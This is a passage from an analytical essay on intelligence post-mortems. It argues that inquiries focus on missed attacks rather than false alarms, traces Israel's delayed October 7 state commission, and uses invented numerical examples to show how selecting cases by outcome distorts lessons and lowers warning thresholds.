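| Unrest before Iran's revolution, 1978 | Miss | Internal CIA review; House Intelligence Committee staff report | CIA; House committee | The shah, a close US ally, was losing control |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Miss | Joint congressional inquiry (2002); 9/11 Commission (2002–04) | Congress; Congress and the president | Almost 3,000 people died, and their families pressed for answers |
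| Iraq's supposed weapons, 2002–03 | False alarm | Senate committee report (2004); presidential commission (2004–05); in Britain, the Butler review (2004) and the Chilcot inquiry (2009–16) | Senate committee; President Bush; British government | A war, after which searchers found no stockpiles |
| Hamas attack on Israel, 2023 | Miss | Internal reviews by the army, security service and police; civilian commission (2024); no state commission by early December 2026 | The agencies themselves; private citizens | About 1,200 people died |

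Seven of the eight rows are misses, though not all of the same kind. Before October 1973 the CIA had concluded that the Arab states would not attack because their armies were weaker. According to CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, its analysts did not explore the possibility that leaders might risk losing a war to gain a political objective. In 2023, by contrast, according to IDA, a US defence research institute, many Israeli analysts and border sentries correctly reported that Hamas was preparing a large attack. Their superiors ignored them, and Israel as a whole still missed the attack.

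The table shows that large inquiries are mostly about misses. It can't show whether false alarms go without a review, because it contains only cases that somebody investigated. Answering that requires starting from false alarms and checking whether they were reviewed.

### Overestimates that governments did review

The Iraq estimate was the same type of error as a false alarm, although it did not warn of an attack, because the agencies reported a danger that was not there. US and British agencies had suspected for years before 2002 that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, and no commission examined whether they were overestimating him. The inquiries came after the invasion. By January 2004, when the former chief weapons inspector David Kay told the Senate that almost everyone had been wrong, more than 500 American troops had died in Iraq.

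The war also provided proof that the estimate was wrong. Proof of this kind is usually missing after a false alarm. Jervis doubted that inspections could ever have shown that Saddam had disarmed. An occupying army could search anywhere and question the scientists, and after months of searching, its failure to find stockpiles was hard to explain away. If the United States had not invaded in 2003, the estimate would have been just as wrong, but its critics could not have proved it.

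The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was an overestimate that influenced a presidential election and an arms race but didn't lead to a war. It was investigated less than Pearl Harbor, which had several full investigations. In 1958 US analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Kennedy later asked his staff how the belief had arisen, and in 1963 a Defense Department official wrote an internal memorandum about it.

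Other overestimates have also received some attention. Around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, the House Intelligence Committee asked a panel of economists to evaluate the CIA's work on the Soviet economy. That slightly weakens Dobbins's complaint that such estimates received little scrutiny, though few people outside the field noticed the panel.

Governments investigate some false alarms as well as missed attacks. The cases in the table suggest that reviews follow errors with visible and damaging outcomes. Missed attacks usually have such outcomes and false alarms usually don't, but the false alarm about Iraq's weapons did.

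The costs need not be deaths. India's 1974 nuclear test killed nobody, but India announced it the same day, and it damaged American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a war but still led to the four reviews that Holland compared, because US analysts had judged in September 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Counting political embarrassment and narrow escapes as costs makes the rule fit more cases but also makes it harder to refute.

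At least one review does not fit well with the pattern of post-mortems following missed attacks. In 1990 the president's advisory board on foreign intelligence re-examined how the agencies had interpreted Soviet fears in 1983 of a surprise nuclear attack. No attack had taken place, and few members of the public knew there had been a scare. The review stayed secret for 25 years. There may be others like it, so it is safest to apply the pattern only to large public inquiries.

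### Israel's inquiries since October 7, 2023

A visible and damaging miss doesn't guarantee an independent review. Bard's *The Israel-Hamas War* describes how the Israeli army, the Shin Bet security service and the police each investigated themselves after the Hamas attack, while many Israelis expected a commission like the one that followed the 1973 war. The Media Line's *What's Preventing Israel's Investigation of the Failure of October 7?* reports that the government set up that commission in November 1973 under the Supreme Court president, Shimon Agranat. ICGS, an Israeli think tank, attributes the commission's creation mainly to public pressure.

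The army published its first findings in February 2025. It found that it had underestimated Hamas's intentions and capabilities, missed warning signs and been unprepared. The Agranat Commission had found the same three faults, according to Center for Israel Education's *February 27, 2025*. BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* reports that the army did not raise its alert level just before the attack, partly because it wanted to protect valuable intelligence sources. In 1973, Zeira had left the Egyptian telephone taps switched off for a similar reason.

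In November 2025 a committee finished a five-month review of 25 of the army's internal investigations. According to Ynetnews, its report faulted military intelligence for failing to detect how Hamas's operations were changing and for neglecting long-term research into the group's growing power. The army then dismissed several officers from reserve duty. They included the former heads of intelligence, operations and the southern command, who had already resigned from active service, according to DW.

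Benson (2026) notes in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* that the military investigations did not examine the political leadership's decisions. A civilian commission did examine them, working through 2024 in protest at the lack of an official inquiry. Its report, covered in Africanews' *Israel civil inquiry blames Netanyahu for October 7 failures* (2024), called for a state commission to be set up immediately. Unlike a group of private citizens, a state commission can summon witnesses and obtain evidence.

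Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister on October 7, initially argued that an inquiry should wait until the war was over. The Israel Democracy Institute's *State Commissions of Inquiry* counters that the army and the State Comptroller investigated while the fighting continued. The Pearl Harbor inquiries partly support both sides. Roosevelt appointed the Roberts Commission 11 days after the attack, at the start of a much larger war, but Congress held a fuller inquiry only after Japan surrendered.

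Netanyahu also objected to how a state commission's members would be chosen. By law the president of the Supreme Court appoints them, and a serving or retired judge has to lead them. Netanyahu, who has argued with the court for years over its powers, proposed that politicians appoint the members instead. But an inquiry appointed by the politicians it is meant to examine would struggle to persuade people that it was independent. Bard reports a widespread view that Netanyahu feared a commission would hold him personally accountable. He had reason to fear this, since the most recent state commission had found him personally responsible in 2024 for a 2021 stampede at Mount Meron that killed 45 people.

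The Israeli government decided in November 2025 to advance its own version of an inquiry into October 7. Its bill passed a first reading only in July 2026, so that the next parliament could revive it, and *Nearly three years after October 7, inquiry delayed by at least another six months* (Ettinger, 2026) reported that no inquiry was likely soon. In the election of October 27, 2026, the opposition parties led by Gadi Eisenkot promised to make a state commission one of their first acts. *Eisenkot bloc puts Oct. 7 probe on backburner* (Levaton) recounts that they seemed to have postponed it within about a week of the new parliament's opening. Under existing law only a government decision can establish a state commission, and Netanyahu still led the caretaker government. An organisation of survivors, former hostages and bereaved families publicly accused the party leaders of setting aside their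 most important promise.

On November 25 parliament passed the opposition's bill in a preliminary reading, by 65 votes to 50. It needed three more readings, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). The bill would create a five-member commission, which would have to publish an interim report within a year. The commission would study the period from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to the return of the last hostage's body in January 2026, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset advances bill to create Oct. 7 inquiry commission* (2026). That period includes all of Eisenkot's four years as head of the army and the time in office of two of his allies, the former prime ministers Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, so the commission would examine Netanyahu's rivals too.

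The commission also became an issue in forming a government. According to JNS's *Eisenkot says bloc agreed on coalition deals* (2026), Eisenkot said on November 30 that talks with Netanyahu's party had reached a dead end, partly because the two sides could not agree on the commission, and the next day he listed it among his bloc's aims. He was preparing to swear in a government the following Monday, according to an Arabic news summary by i24NEWS on December 3. If he succeeds, his cabinet could set up the commission without waiting for the bill.

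More than three years passed between the October 7 attack and that vote, while the Agranat Commission was at work within weeks of the 1973 attack. Israel lost more than twice as many people in the 1973 war as on October 7, but public demand for an inquiry was also strong in 2023. The larger difference was that the government gave way to the demand after the 1973 war and held out against it after October 7. The September 11 case falls between the two, because President Bush at first resisted an independent commission but agreed to it after pressure from victims' families and Congress.

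### Why false alarms rarely lead to an inquiry

Grabo wrote that "a non-event attracts no attention". An attack has a date, a place and victims, which all help to start and define an inquiry. The Israeli bill could name the events that mark the start and end of the period it covers, and bereaved families watched from the gallery as it passed its preliminary reading. When a predicted attack doesn't come, no day stands out as the one when something went wrong, and no families are bereaved.

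A false alarm can be expensive, but the cost is usually spread across many people. To take invented figures, if a country of 10 million people called up 100,000 reservists for two weeks, at $2,000 a week each in pay and lost work, the total would be $400 million, or $40 per inhabitant. Few people would campaign for a commission over a loss that small. According to The Cipher Brief's article, an official who acts on a false alarm may suffer visible personal consequences. That gives one person a grievance, but he or she may well prefer that everyone forget the episode.

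Often nobody can show that a warning was wrong, because the adversary may only have postponed the attack, as Hitler repeatedly did before May 1940. Grabo lists many reasons for postponing an attack, including bad weather, late supplies, mediation by another country and a suspicion that the enemy knows the date. According to a reader's comment on War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, American commanders in Vietnam expected a North Vietnamese offensive at the Tet holiday in early 1972, but it began more than a month later, on March 30, while General Abrams and other senior officials were out of the country.

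Timing is also the part of a warning that analysts are most likely to get wrong. Haim Bar-Lev, a former Israeli chief of staff, distinguished surprise in method, place and time, and thought the Arab states had achieved only surprise in time in 1973. Shlaim (1976) suggests in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that Israel was arguably surprised in all three. If Bar-Lev was right, an analyst who correctly predicted where and how Egypt would attack could still have issued a false alarm every week until October.

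A self-negating warning is even harder to judge, because if it succeeds, the attack it predicted does not happen. In early December 1980 the Carter administration warned publicly that Soviet forces were ready to enter Poland, but they stayed out. The Western warnings may have influenced the Soviet leaders, or the Polish leaders may have convinced them that Poland could suppress the opposition by itself, as it did a year later under martial law. Or Moscow may only have wanted to frighten the Poles. The same uncertainty applies to the spring of 1973, when Israel increased its readiness against an Egyptian attack that did not come. Accounts differ on whether Egypt was bluffing or had planned an attack and postponed it.

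An agency that prevents attacks in this way can end up with a worse record than one that doesn't. The invented agency gave 26 warnings, of which 3 were hits and 23 were false alarms, and it missed 7 attacks. If its government responded to every warning, and this persuaded the adversary to call off 2 of the 3 attacks the agency had warned of, its record would be 1 hit, 25 false alarms and 7 misses.

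| | No attack called off | Two attacks called off |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by an attack | 3 of 26 (11.5%) | 1 of 26 (3.8%) |
| Recorded attacks that the agency missed | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |

The agency's evidence and judgement are the same in both columns. Its warnings have prevented two attacks, and a reviewer with only the record would think it both more alarmist and more negligent. The adversary's archives could correct this impression, but they may not open for decades, if at all.

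In the example, 23 of the 25 apparent false alarms really were false, so it would be a mistake to conclude that most false alarms prevented an attack. An agency can always claim that its warning deterred an attack, and that claim is equally hard to prove or refute.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn of false alarms and thwarted attacks. Grabo observed in 1987 that the true story of intelligence in the Second World War had become public only within the past few years. Agencies have good reason to hide a success, since they may lose a source if they describe how they discovered a plan. But a government can't classify the fact that an attack has taken place. Betts argued in a War Room podcast that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones. He may well be right, but outsiders have no complete list to check his claim against, and the agencies that hold the information benefit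 from it.

### A correct warning: Ukraine, 2022

The US warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine was correct and unusually public. From November 2021, American officials told allies that Russia was preparing a large attack, and they later released some of the supporting intelligence. On February 18, 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russian forces crossed the border on February 24.

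For about a week before that, the warning was close to being recorded as a false alarm. Press reports had named February 16 as a likely date for the invasion, and Russian officials mocked the Americans when the day passed quietly. President Volodymyr Zelensky had complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. On February 17 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that he would be relieved if Russia did not invade and would gladly accept criticism for having been wrong. If Putin had called the invasion off that week, the damage to Ukraine's economy would have been the warning's most visible result.

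No government appears to have set up a public commission to study how intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Journalists reconstructed the story at length, largely from interviews with the officials who had given the warning. The official review that followed was about a mistake. US agencies had expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly and underestimated the Ukrainian resistance. In May 2022, under pressure from the Senate Intelligence Committee, they began an internal review of how they judge a foreign army's will to fight. The senators were also concerned about Afghanistan, where the agencies had made the opposite mistake in 2021 by predicting that government forces would hold out longer than they did.

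French officials, by contrast, had thought a full invasion unlikely, and within weeks of its start the head of French military intelligence lost his post, reportedly because of that misjudgement. The invasion was as visible and destructive as any event in the table, so the narrower rule needs a qualification. A disaster leads people to look for errors and review the ones they find. A correct warning gives people little to complain about, and Shryock traced most of the early American post-mortems to complaints.

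### The case for reviewing misses first

Giving misses priority is reasonable because people die in them, their relatives are owed an explanation, and officials who were negligent may still be in charge of preventing the next attack. Attention after a miss can also produce lasting changes. Within weeks of North Korea's surprise attack in June 1950, US agencies set up an interagency group, soon called the Watch Committee, which met weekly to look for signs of hostilities. Grabo, who worked for it, records that it lasted 25 years.

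The invented agency had 7 misses and 23 false alarms, so its misses did more harm in total if each was more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm (23/7). If a miss is 9 times as harmful, the ratio at which acting on a 10% chance of attack begins to make sense, misses account for 73% of the harm. If it is 100 times as harmful, they account for 97%. A surprise attack can easily do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary alert, though perhaps not 100 times as much as a long mobilisation.

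The capacity to investigate is also limited, though money is probably the smallest constraint. The Israeli bill would initially give the commission about $2 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of a war. Experienced investigators and the attention of senior officials are scarcer, and witnesses who are preparing testimony have less time to watch the adversary. Nobody could hold full inquiries into 23 false alarms, let alone 967 cases in which no warning was given and no attack came.

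But the harm an error did is a poor guide to how much another review will teach. Several bodies had investigated Pearl Harbor before Congress began its inquiry, and an Israeli state commission would follow at least 25 internal army investigations. Those later inquiries can be justified because the earlier ones left out important people or lacked powers. Still, a fifth inquiry into one miss probably teaches less about how to warn than a first inquiry into a false alarm, even if the miss did far more harm.

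## What a set of failures cannot show about causes

Another inquiry into a missed attack adds detail, but it can't show which common features of missed attacks caused agencies to miss them. Jervis gives the example of oxygen, which was present at every intelligence failure. A reviewer who looked only for what failures share would have to count it as a cause. We can rule it out because we know it was also present at every success. Reviewers rarely know whether the causes they list, such as a quarrel between agencies or a leader who didn't want to hear bad news, were present at successes too.

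Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018) discussed this problem, selection on the outcome, in *Roundtable 10-15*, in connection with a book on intelligence successes and failures. Jervis wrote in the introduction that a factor found in every failure may be only a necessary condition, one that failure requires but that is often present when nothing goes wrong. He added that almost all studies of intelligence failure, including his own, had looked only at failures, even though he had urged others to study successes.

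The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war, for example, documented how Tony Blair's government exaggerated the danger and bypassed normal procedures. But Jervis doubted "the comforting thought that only bad policies require unacceptable behaviors". He noted that the questionable legality of NATO's intervention in Kosovo had largely not troubled the British, who generally thought the intervention had turned out fairly well. If a legally doubtful war can succeed, doubtful legality alone can't explain why another failed.

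### An indicator that preceded nine attacks in ten

The invented agency watched an adversary for 1,000 periods, 10 of which ended in an attack. Suppose a commission studies the 10 attacks and finds that the adversary had cancelled its officers' leave before 9 of them. It recommends that analysts treat cancelled leave as an indicator, meaning an observable sign that an attack is coming. Whether this is good advice depends on how often the adversary cancelled leave in the 990 quiet periods, which the commission didn't study. The table gives three possibilities.

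| Quiet periods with leave cancelled | Attack periods with leave cancelled | All periods with leave cancelled | Chance of attack when leave is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 990 | 9 of 10 | 18 | 50% |
| 90 of 990 | 9 of 10 | 99 | About 9% |
| 891 of 990 | 9 of 10 | 900 | 1% |

The last column gives the share of periods with leave cancelled that were attack periods. In the bottom row, the adversary cancels leave in nine periods out of ten whatever it is planning. The chance of attack is then 1%, the base rate, whether or not leave is cancelled, so the indicator is worthless. But the commission sees "9 of 10" in all three cases and would make the same recommendation each time.

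An indicator's value depends on the ratio of its frequency before attacks to its frequency in quiet periods. Multiplying the ordinary odds of an attack, 1 to 99, by this ratio gives the odds of an attack when the indicator appears. In the top row the ratio is 90% divided by about 0.9%, or 99, which makes the odds even. In the middle row it is 9.9, and the odds are about 1 to 10. In the bottom row it is 1, so the odds don't change. The ratio can't be calculated from attacks alone, because they don't show how often the indicator appears in quiet periods.

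The commission could even rank two indicators in the wrong order. Suppose the adversary moved bridging equipment to the border before only 3 of the 10 attacks, and in 1 quiet period. The commission might dismiss this indicator as unreliable, since most attacks came without it. Yet an attack followed in 3 of the 4 periods when the equipment moved, or 75%, while cancelled leave might not help predict attacks at all. In that case, checking just 20 quiet periods, chosen at random, would show that cancelled leave is a useless indicator, because it would appear in about 18 of them.

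A reviewer's question determines which cases she needs to compare. To learn which signs precede attacks, she has to compare attack periods with quiet ones. To learn why the agency misses attacks, she has to compare its misses with its hits. If analysts disagreed before all 7 misses but also before all 3 hits, disagreement doesn't explain the misses.

### Bad luck and bad judgement

Jervis (2022) argued in *Why postmortems fail* that political pressure and psychological biases usually lead reviewers to use flawed methods, so their results are limited and often misleading. Among other faults, he says, reviewers use hindsight naively and neglect the comparative method, in which they would check whether a supposed cause was also present when things went well. Reviewers also tend to assume that anyone who reached a wrong conclusion must have reasoned badly.

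That assumption does not account for the fact that unlikely events sometimes happen. Jervis's example is Iran. An analyst who thought in 1978 that the shah would probably keep power may have judged the odds correctly, even though the shah fell early in 1979. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman makes the same point about a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it. A general whose odds are always right will still lose three in ten such battles, so one defeat is weak evidence of bad judgement.

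Wolf's *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence* applies this reasoning to Iraq. If the odds that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction were about five to one, he wrote, finding none would hardly be a reason to fault the estimate. Those odds leave a one-in-six chance of finding nothing. Repeated errors would be harder to excuse. If the cases are independent, an analyst who correctly gives five-to-one odds has only a 1-in-216 chance of being wrong three times in a row.

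To judge an analyst's odds, a reviewer has to count all the estimates, including the correct ones. If the analyst makes 60 estimates at odds of five to one, and those odds are right, about 10 of the estimates will be wrong. Someone who reads only those 10 will see an analyst who was confident and wrong every time, and can't tell from them that the odds were right.

Before some events, there is probably nothing for analysts to find. On November 9, 1989, an East German official made ambiguous remarks about border crossings at an improvised press conference. Crowds went to the Berlin Wall within hours, and guards began letting them through. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that calling this an intelligence failure presumes US agencies could have predicted remarks whose effect the official himself didn't foresee. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework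 for postmortems of European foreign policy*, start by asking the more useful question of whether decision-makers should have been surprised.

Bad luck doesn't excuse mistakes that reviewers can identify independently of the outcome. Econlib (2015) quotes the book *Superforecasting* on Jervis's study of the Iraq estimate. Jervis thought the agencies' conclusion was wrong but reasonable. He also found errors they could have corrected, and fixing these would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. *Superforecasting* treats this as a devastating criticism, because members of Congress who wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt would not have accepted a probability of 60% or 70%.

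Good luck can make a decision look better than it was. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that the success of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound doesn't prove it was a reasonable risk. President Obama was unsure whether the intelligence was strong enough. By most accounts he was less confident than his advisers that bin Laden was there, so his estimate was less accurate than theirs, but the raid he ordered succeeded. Researchers who add successes to a study need to be as sceptical of them as they are of failures.

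### What happens when researchers add more cases

In the 1970s most of what scholars knew about warning came from studies of famous surprises. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued that important biases affect such retrospective studies and that readers should treat their explanations of warning failures with caution. He also opposed judging warnings by their accuracy without considering the policies they served.

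Chan doubted a popular proposal that some other countries adopt a pluralistic system, in which several agencies make competing assessments. He thought this was unlikely to solve the problems that reformers blamed for past surprises, and might make them worse. Betts's comparison of Israel with the United States gives Chan's doubts some support, because the United States already had competing agencies and was also surprised in October 1973.

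The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that adding cases can change a conclusion. She retested three influential arguments about economics and politics. None concerned intelligence, but all relied on cases chosen by their outcome, which is also how governments choose subjects for post-mortems.

The first argument was that controlling workers helps a poor country grow. Scholars had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments repressed or co-opted labour. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and fairly frequent strikes, to 4, for banned or government-controlled unions or severe violence against workers. She then compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. In the larger sample, which included slow-growing countries, labour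 repression accounted for only about 7% of the variation in growth, and growth was if anything slightly lower where repression was greater. The pattern in the famous cases disappeared in this more representative sample, but that didn't disprove the argument, because her measure was rough and she didn't control for other influences on growth.

Geddes would have reached the opposite conclusion if she had studied only East Asia, where repression accounted for 56% of the variation. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Choosing that region therefore amounts to choosing fast growers, even when growth is not the reason for the choice. Governments make a similar mistake when they choose which intelligence errors to investigate in response to public anger, because the public is angriest about visible disasters.

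The second argument came from Theda Skocpol's book on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, which argued that foreign military threats help to start revolutions in countries with independent landowning elites and self-governing villages. Skocpol compared these countries with some that had no revolution, but the comparison didn't test the claim about military threats. Geddes identified nine Latin American countries with such elites and villages, and found eight defeats in which they were invaded or lost territory. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, preceded a revolution within 20 years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

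Geddes thought this cast doubt on Skocpol's argument without settling the matter. Her test weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the rate of revolution after defeats has to be compared with the rate in other periods, just as the invented commission needed the quiet periods. A revolution followed one of the eight defeats, Bolivia's, which is a rate of 12.5%. Between independence and 1990 the nine countries also had roughly 65 twenty-year periods that did not follow a defeat, and two of these, or about 3%, contained a revolution. Eight defeats are too few to tell whether defeat made revolution about four times as likely or Bolivia was a coincidence. Even if defeats had no effect, the chance that at least one revolution would follow eight of them is more than one in five.

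The third argument depended on when the study ended. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested that groups competing over a country's income would eventually see that pushing up inflation was futile. His study of Chile ended in 1961, when inflation was 10%, down from 84% in 1955. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this. The low figures of 1960 and 1961 looked like a brief exception under a conservative president.

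The period a post-mortem examines also ends on the day of the attack, a date chosen because of the outcome. If reports of threats increased over the preceding summer, the increase will look like a build-up to the attack. A reviewer who plotted ten years of reports might find a similar increase every summer.

### Comparing failures with successes

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, studied successes as well as failures in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compared Pearl Harbor with the American victory at Midway, and the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa with a plot to bomb New York landmarks that the FBI stopped in 1993. He concluded that preventing an attack requires precise, tactical warning, such as the time and place of the attack, and leaders who are willing to act on it. This contradicts the common lesson of Pearl Harbor and September 11 that agencies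 mainly needed to interpret the broad signals they already had more imaginatively.

The British Psychological Society's *Success Versus Failure* warns that a difference between successes and failures can be a consequence of success. Before the Battle of Midway, American codebreakers suspected that Midway was the Japanese target. To check, they had the garrison there broadcast a false report that it was short of fresh water. The Japanese repeated the report using their code name for the target, which confirmed the suspicion. The precise warning existed partly because people had taken an imprecise one seriously. Comparing precise warnings with vague ones may therefore understate how much the people who receive them matter.

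Bar-Joseph and McDermott, who trace intelligence failures to the personalities of individual leaders, made a more controlled comparison in *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017). They studied three countries that had just suffered a surprise attack and asked how each used intelligence later in the same war.

| Country | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Stalin rejects warnings of the German invasion in June (miss) | Stalin accepts intelligence that Japan won't attack Siberia, and moves troops west to defend Moscow (correct silence) |
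| United States, 1950 | North Korea's invasion of the South surprises US officials in June (miss) | General Douglas MacArthur disregards evidence that China will intervene (miss) |
| Israel, 1973 | Egypt and Syria attack on October 6 (miss) | On October 12, Israel learns that Egypt is preparing a new offensive, and gets ready for it (hit) |

Each pair comes from the same war, so the comparison controls for many factors that would differ between, say, Pearl Harbor and October 1973. Bar-Joseph and McDermott concluded that narcissism and a strong need for certainty make leaders less likely to learn from the first surprise.

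MacArthur didn't adapt, and his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, protected him from unwelcome news. When American troops captured Chinese soldiers, Willoughby insisted that the prisoners were North Koreans, and later claimed that the Chinese units were only volunteers. Israeli leaders did adapt, and listened to people outside Prime Minister Golda Meir's inner circle and to officers who disagreed with Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence.

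The reviewers in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues praised the design but disagreed about how well the book demonstrated learning. One reviewer, Dahl, was not convinced. He wrote that the evidence that Stalin had learned seemed to consist largely of his rejecting warnings in June and listening to intelligence in October. The theory is supposed to explain that change, so the change can't also prove that he learned. On Korea, Dahl thought a failure to learn needed explaining as much as the second surprise did.

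Friedman, another reviewer, found the book convincing on how Stalin and the Israeli leaders changed. But he pointed out that MacArthur was probably not responsible for the first surprise in Korea, so it isn't obvious what MacArthur should have learned from it. Friedman also thought that circumstances could explain part of the improvement in the other two countries, because during a war leaders pay more attention to intelligence, agencies have more resources, and signs of attack are harder to ignore.

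Bar-Joseph and McDermott explain Stalin's good judgement in October by his fear of being wrong again. Joshua Rovner asked what evidence would count against this theory, noting that if Stalin had also misjudged Japan, they could have blamed his narcissism. Because the theory can explain either result, it gains little support from the one that occurred.

McDermott agreed that the book couldn't show how these traits affect leaders who haven't recently suffered a surprise. Bar-Joseph defended the focus on individuals by citing people who saw similar evidence and disagreed about it, such as Stalin and his general Georgy Zhukov in 1941. This is a good argument against blaming noise alone, because the amount of noise can't explain why the two disagreed. But it doesn't show that Zhukov's way of reading evidence was better in general, because Bar-Joseph picked the example knowing that Zhukov had been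 right.

The six cases include four misses, one hit and one correct silence, but no false alarm. An open-minded leader may accept more correct warnings and also more mistaken ones, and the book has no cases from which to estimate how many more. Zeira's career suggests that the missing cases matter. According to Rovner, the reassuring analyses Zeira gave before October 1973 encouraged him to see himself as a guard against alarmism. When Israel raised its readiness that spring and no attack came, the trait that Bar-Joseph and McDermott blame for the October disaster looked like good judgement.

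### What one failure can show

Studies of a single failure can't test causes, but Geddes thought they were ideal for working out in detail how something happened and for suggesting possible causes. Reviewers can also sometimes show that a procedure was broken without any comparison, because the fault is in its logic.

Jervis found such a fault when he studied why the CIA had not foreseen Iran's revolution. According to Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, only two CIA analysts covered Iranian politics, and two more covered the economy. Because the shah had not cracked down on the opposition, the analysts believed it didn't threaten him. But they expected a crackdown only if the crisis became very severe, so this indicator could appear only when it was too late to give much warning. Even when the crisis did become very severe, the shah didn't crack down. According to Defense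 Media Network, the analysts also failed to appreciate how hard the Carter administration was pressing him not to use force.

By the analysts' own reasoning, the shah would hold back if the opposition was weak, and would also hold back for a long time if it was strong. His restraint was about equally likely in both cases, so, like cancelled leave in the bottom row of the table, it was almost useless as evidence of the opposition's strength. A reviewer can work this out from the analysts' assumptions, without studying any other revolution.

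Showing that a procedure failed doesn't show that the failure caused the disaster. The 9/11 Commission found that US agencies failed to put two of the hijackers on a watchlist. CIA's *Reflections on Readings 911* points out that the Commission also thought watchlisting alone was unlikely to have prevented the attacks. The fault was still worth fixing, because a watchlist entry might let border officers stop someone else.

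Tracing a single case is much less reliable when a sensible rule happens to give the wrong answer. Suppose analysts ignore a source's tenth warning because his first nine were false, and the tenth turns out to be true. An investigator who examines only the tenth warning may recommend that analysts take such sources more seriously, without knowing that their rule gave the right answer the other nine times.

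## How reviewing only misses changes the threshold for warning

Whether analysts should ignore a source whose first nine warnings were false depends partly on the harm the tenth attack would do if the warning were true. If that warning has a 10% chance of being right, ignoring it is sensible when the attack would be minor and the response expensive, but reckless when the attack could kill thousands and the response is cheap. Any advice about when to warn assumes something about how bad a missed attack is compared with an unnecessary response, even if the assumption is unstated. Reviewers who examine only misses see the harm done when no one warned but not the expense and disruption that warnings cause, so their advice is likely to lower the threshold for warning.

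### The rule for a rational threshold

Suppose that, on the evidence available, an attack has probability p. Let C_miss be the harm of staying silent before an attack and C_fa the harm of warning when no attack comes, each compared with having made the right choice. Silence then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa. Warning is the better choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_fa, which is the same as

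p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If a miss does 9 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, the figure in Grabo's remark about dispersing the fleet at Pearl Harbor. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1%. To use the rule, analysts need to know only how many false alarms would do as much harm as one miss, not the dollar cost of either.

The costs also depend on what a government can do with a warning. Suppose mobilising costs 10 units, an attack on an unprepared country costs 100, and mobilising would prevent only half that loss. If an attack comes, the total cost is 100 without a warning and 60 with one, a difference of 40. The threshold for warning is then 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, compared with 10% if mobilising prevented the whole loss.

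Suppose an agency's managers expect an inquiry after every miss and none after a false alarm. False alarms still harm the country, but the managers have less reason to care about them. If a miss does 9 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the managers count only a tenth of a false alarm's harm, their threshold for warning drops from 10% to about 1.1%. In the invented agency, where an attack follows 1% of all periods, they would warn whenever the evidence was even slightly more alarming than average. If they gave false alarms no weight, the threshold would be zero and they would warn in every period.

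### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The table shows what happens over the invented agency's 1,000 periods at successively lower cutoffs. The cutoff is the score above which the agency warns. As before, scores average 0 in quiet periods and 1.5 before attacks.

| Cutoff | Misses | False alarms | Extra false alarms for each miss avoided since the row above | Chance of attack when the score is exactly at the cutoff |
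|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.9 | 23 | | 6.2% |
| 1.5 | 5.0 | 66 | 23 | 3.0% |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 157 | 47 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 305 | 99 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 495 | 206 | 0.3% |

Lowering the cutoff from 2.0 to 1.0 cuts misses from about 7 to 3 and raises false alarms from about 23 to 157. The agency therefore accepts about 35 extra false alarms for each miss it avoids (134.6 divided by 3.83, before rounding). A reviewer who reads only the files on missed attacks sees about four fewer misses but none of the added false alarms.

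The change is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 35 false alarms. If a miss is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, the change makes things worse, and if it is 100 times as harmful, the change makes them much better. A reviewer who praises the lower cutoff may therefore be right, but she would have praised it however harmful false alarms were, because each lowering of the cutoff in the table reduces misses. She could not learn from her files when to stop, even though each further step prevents fewer misses and adds more false alarms.

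The best cutoff may also lie between the two being debated. If a miss does as much harm as 35 false alarms, cutoffs of 2.0 and 1.0 do equal harm, and a cutoff of about 1.4 does roughly 9% less harm than either.

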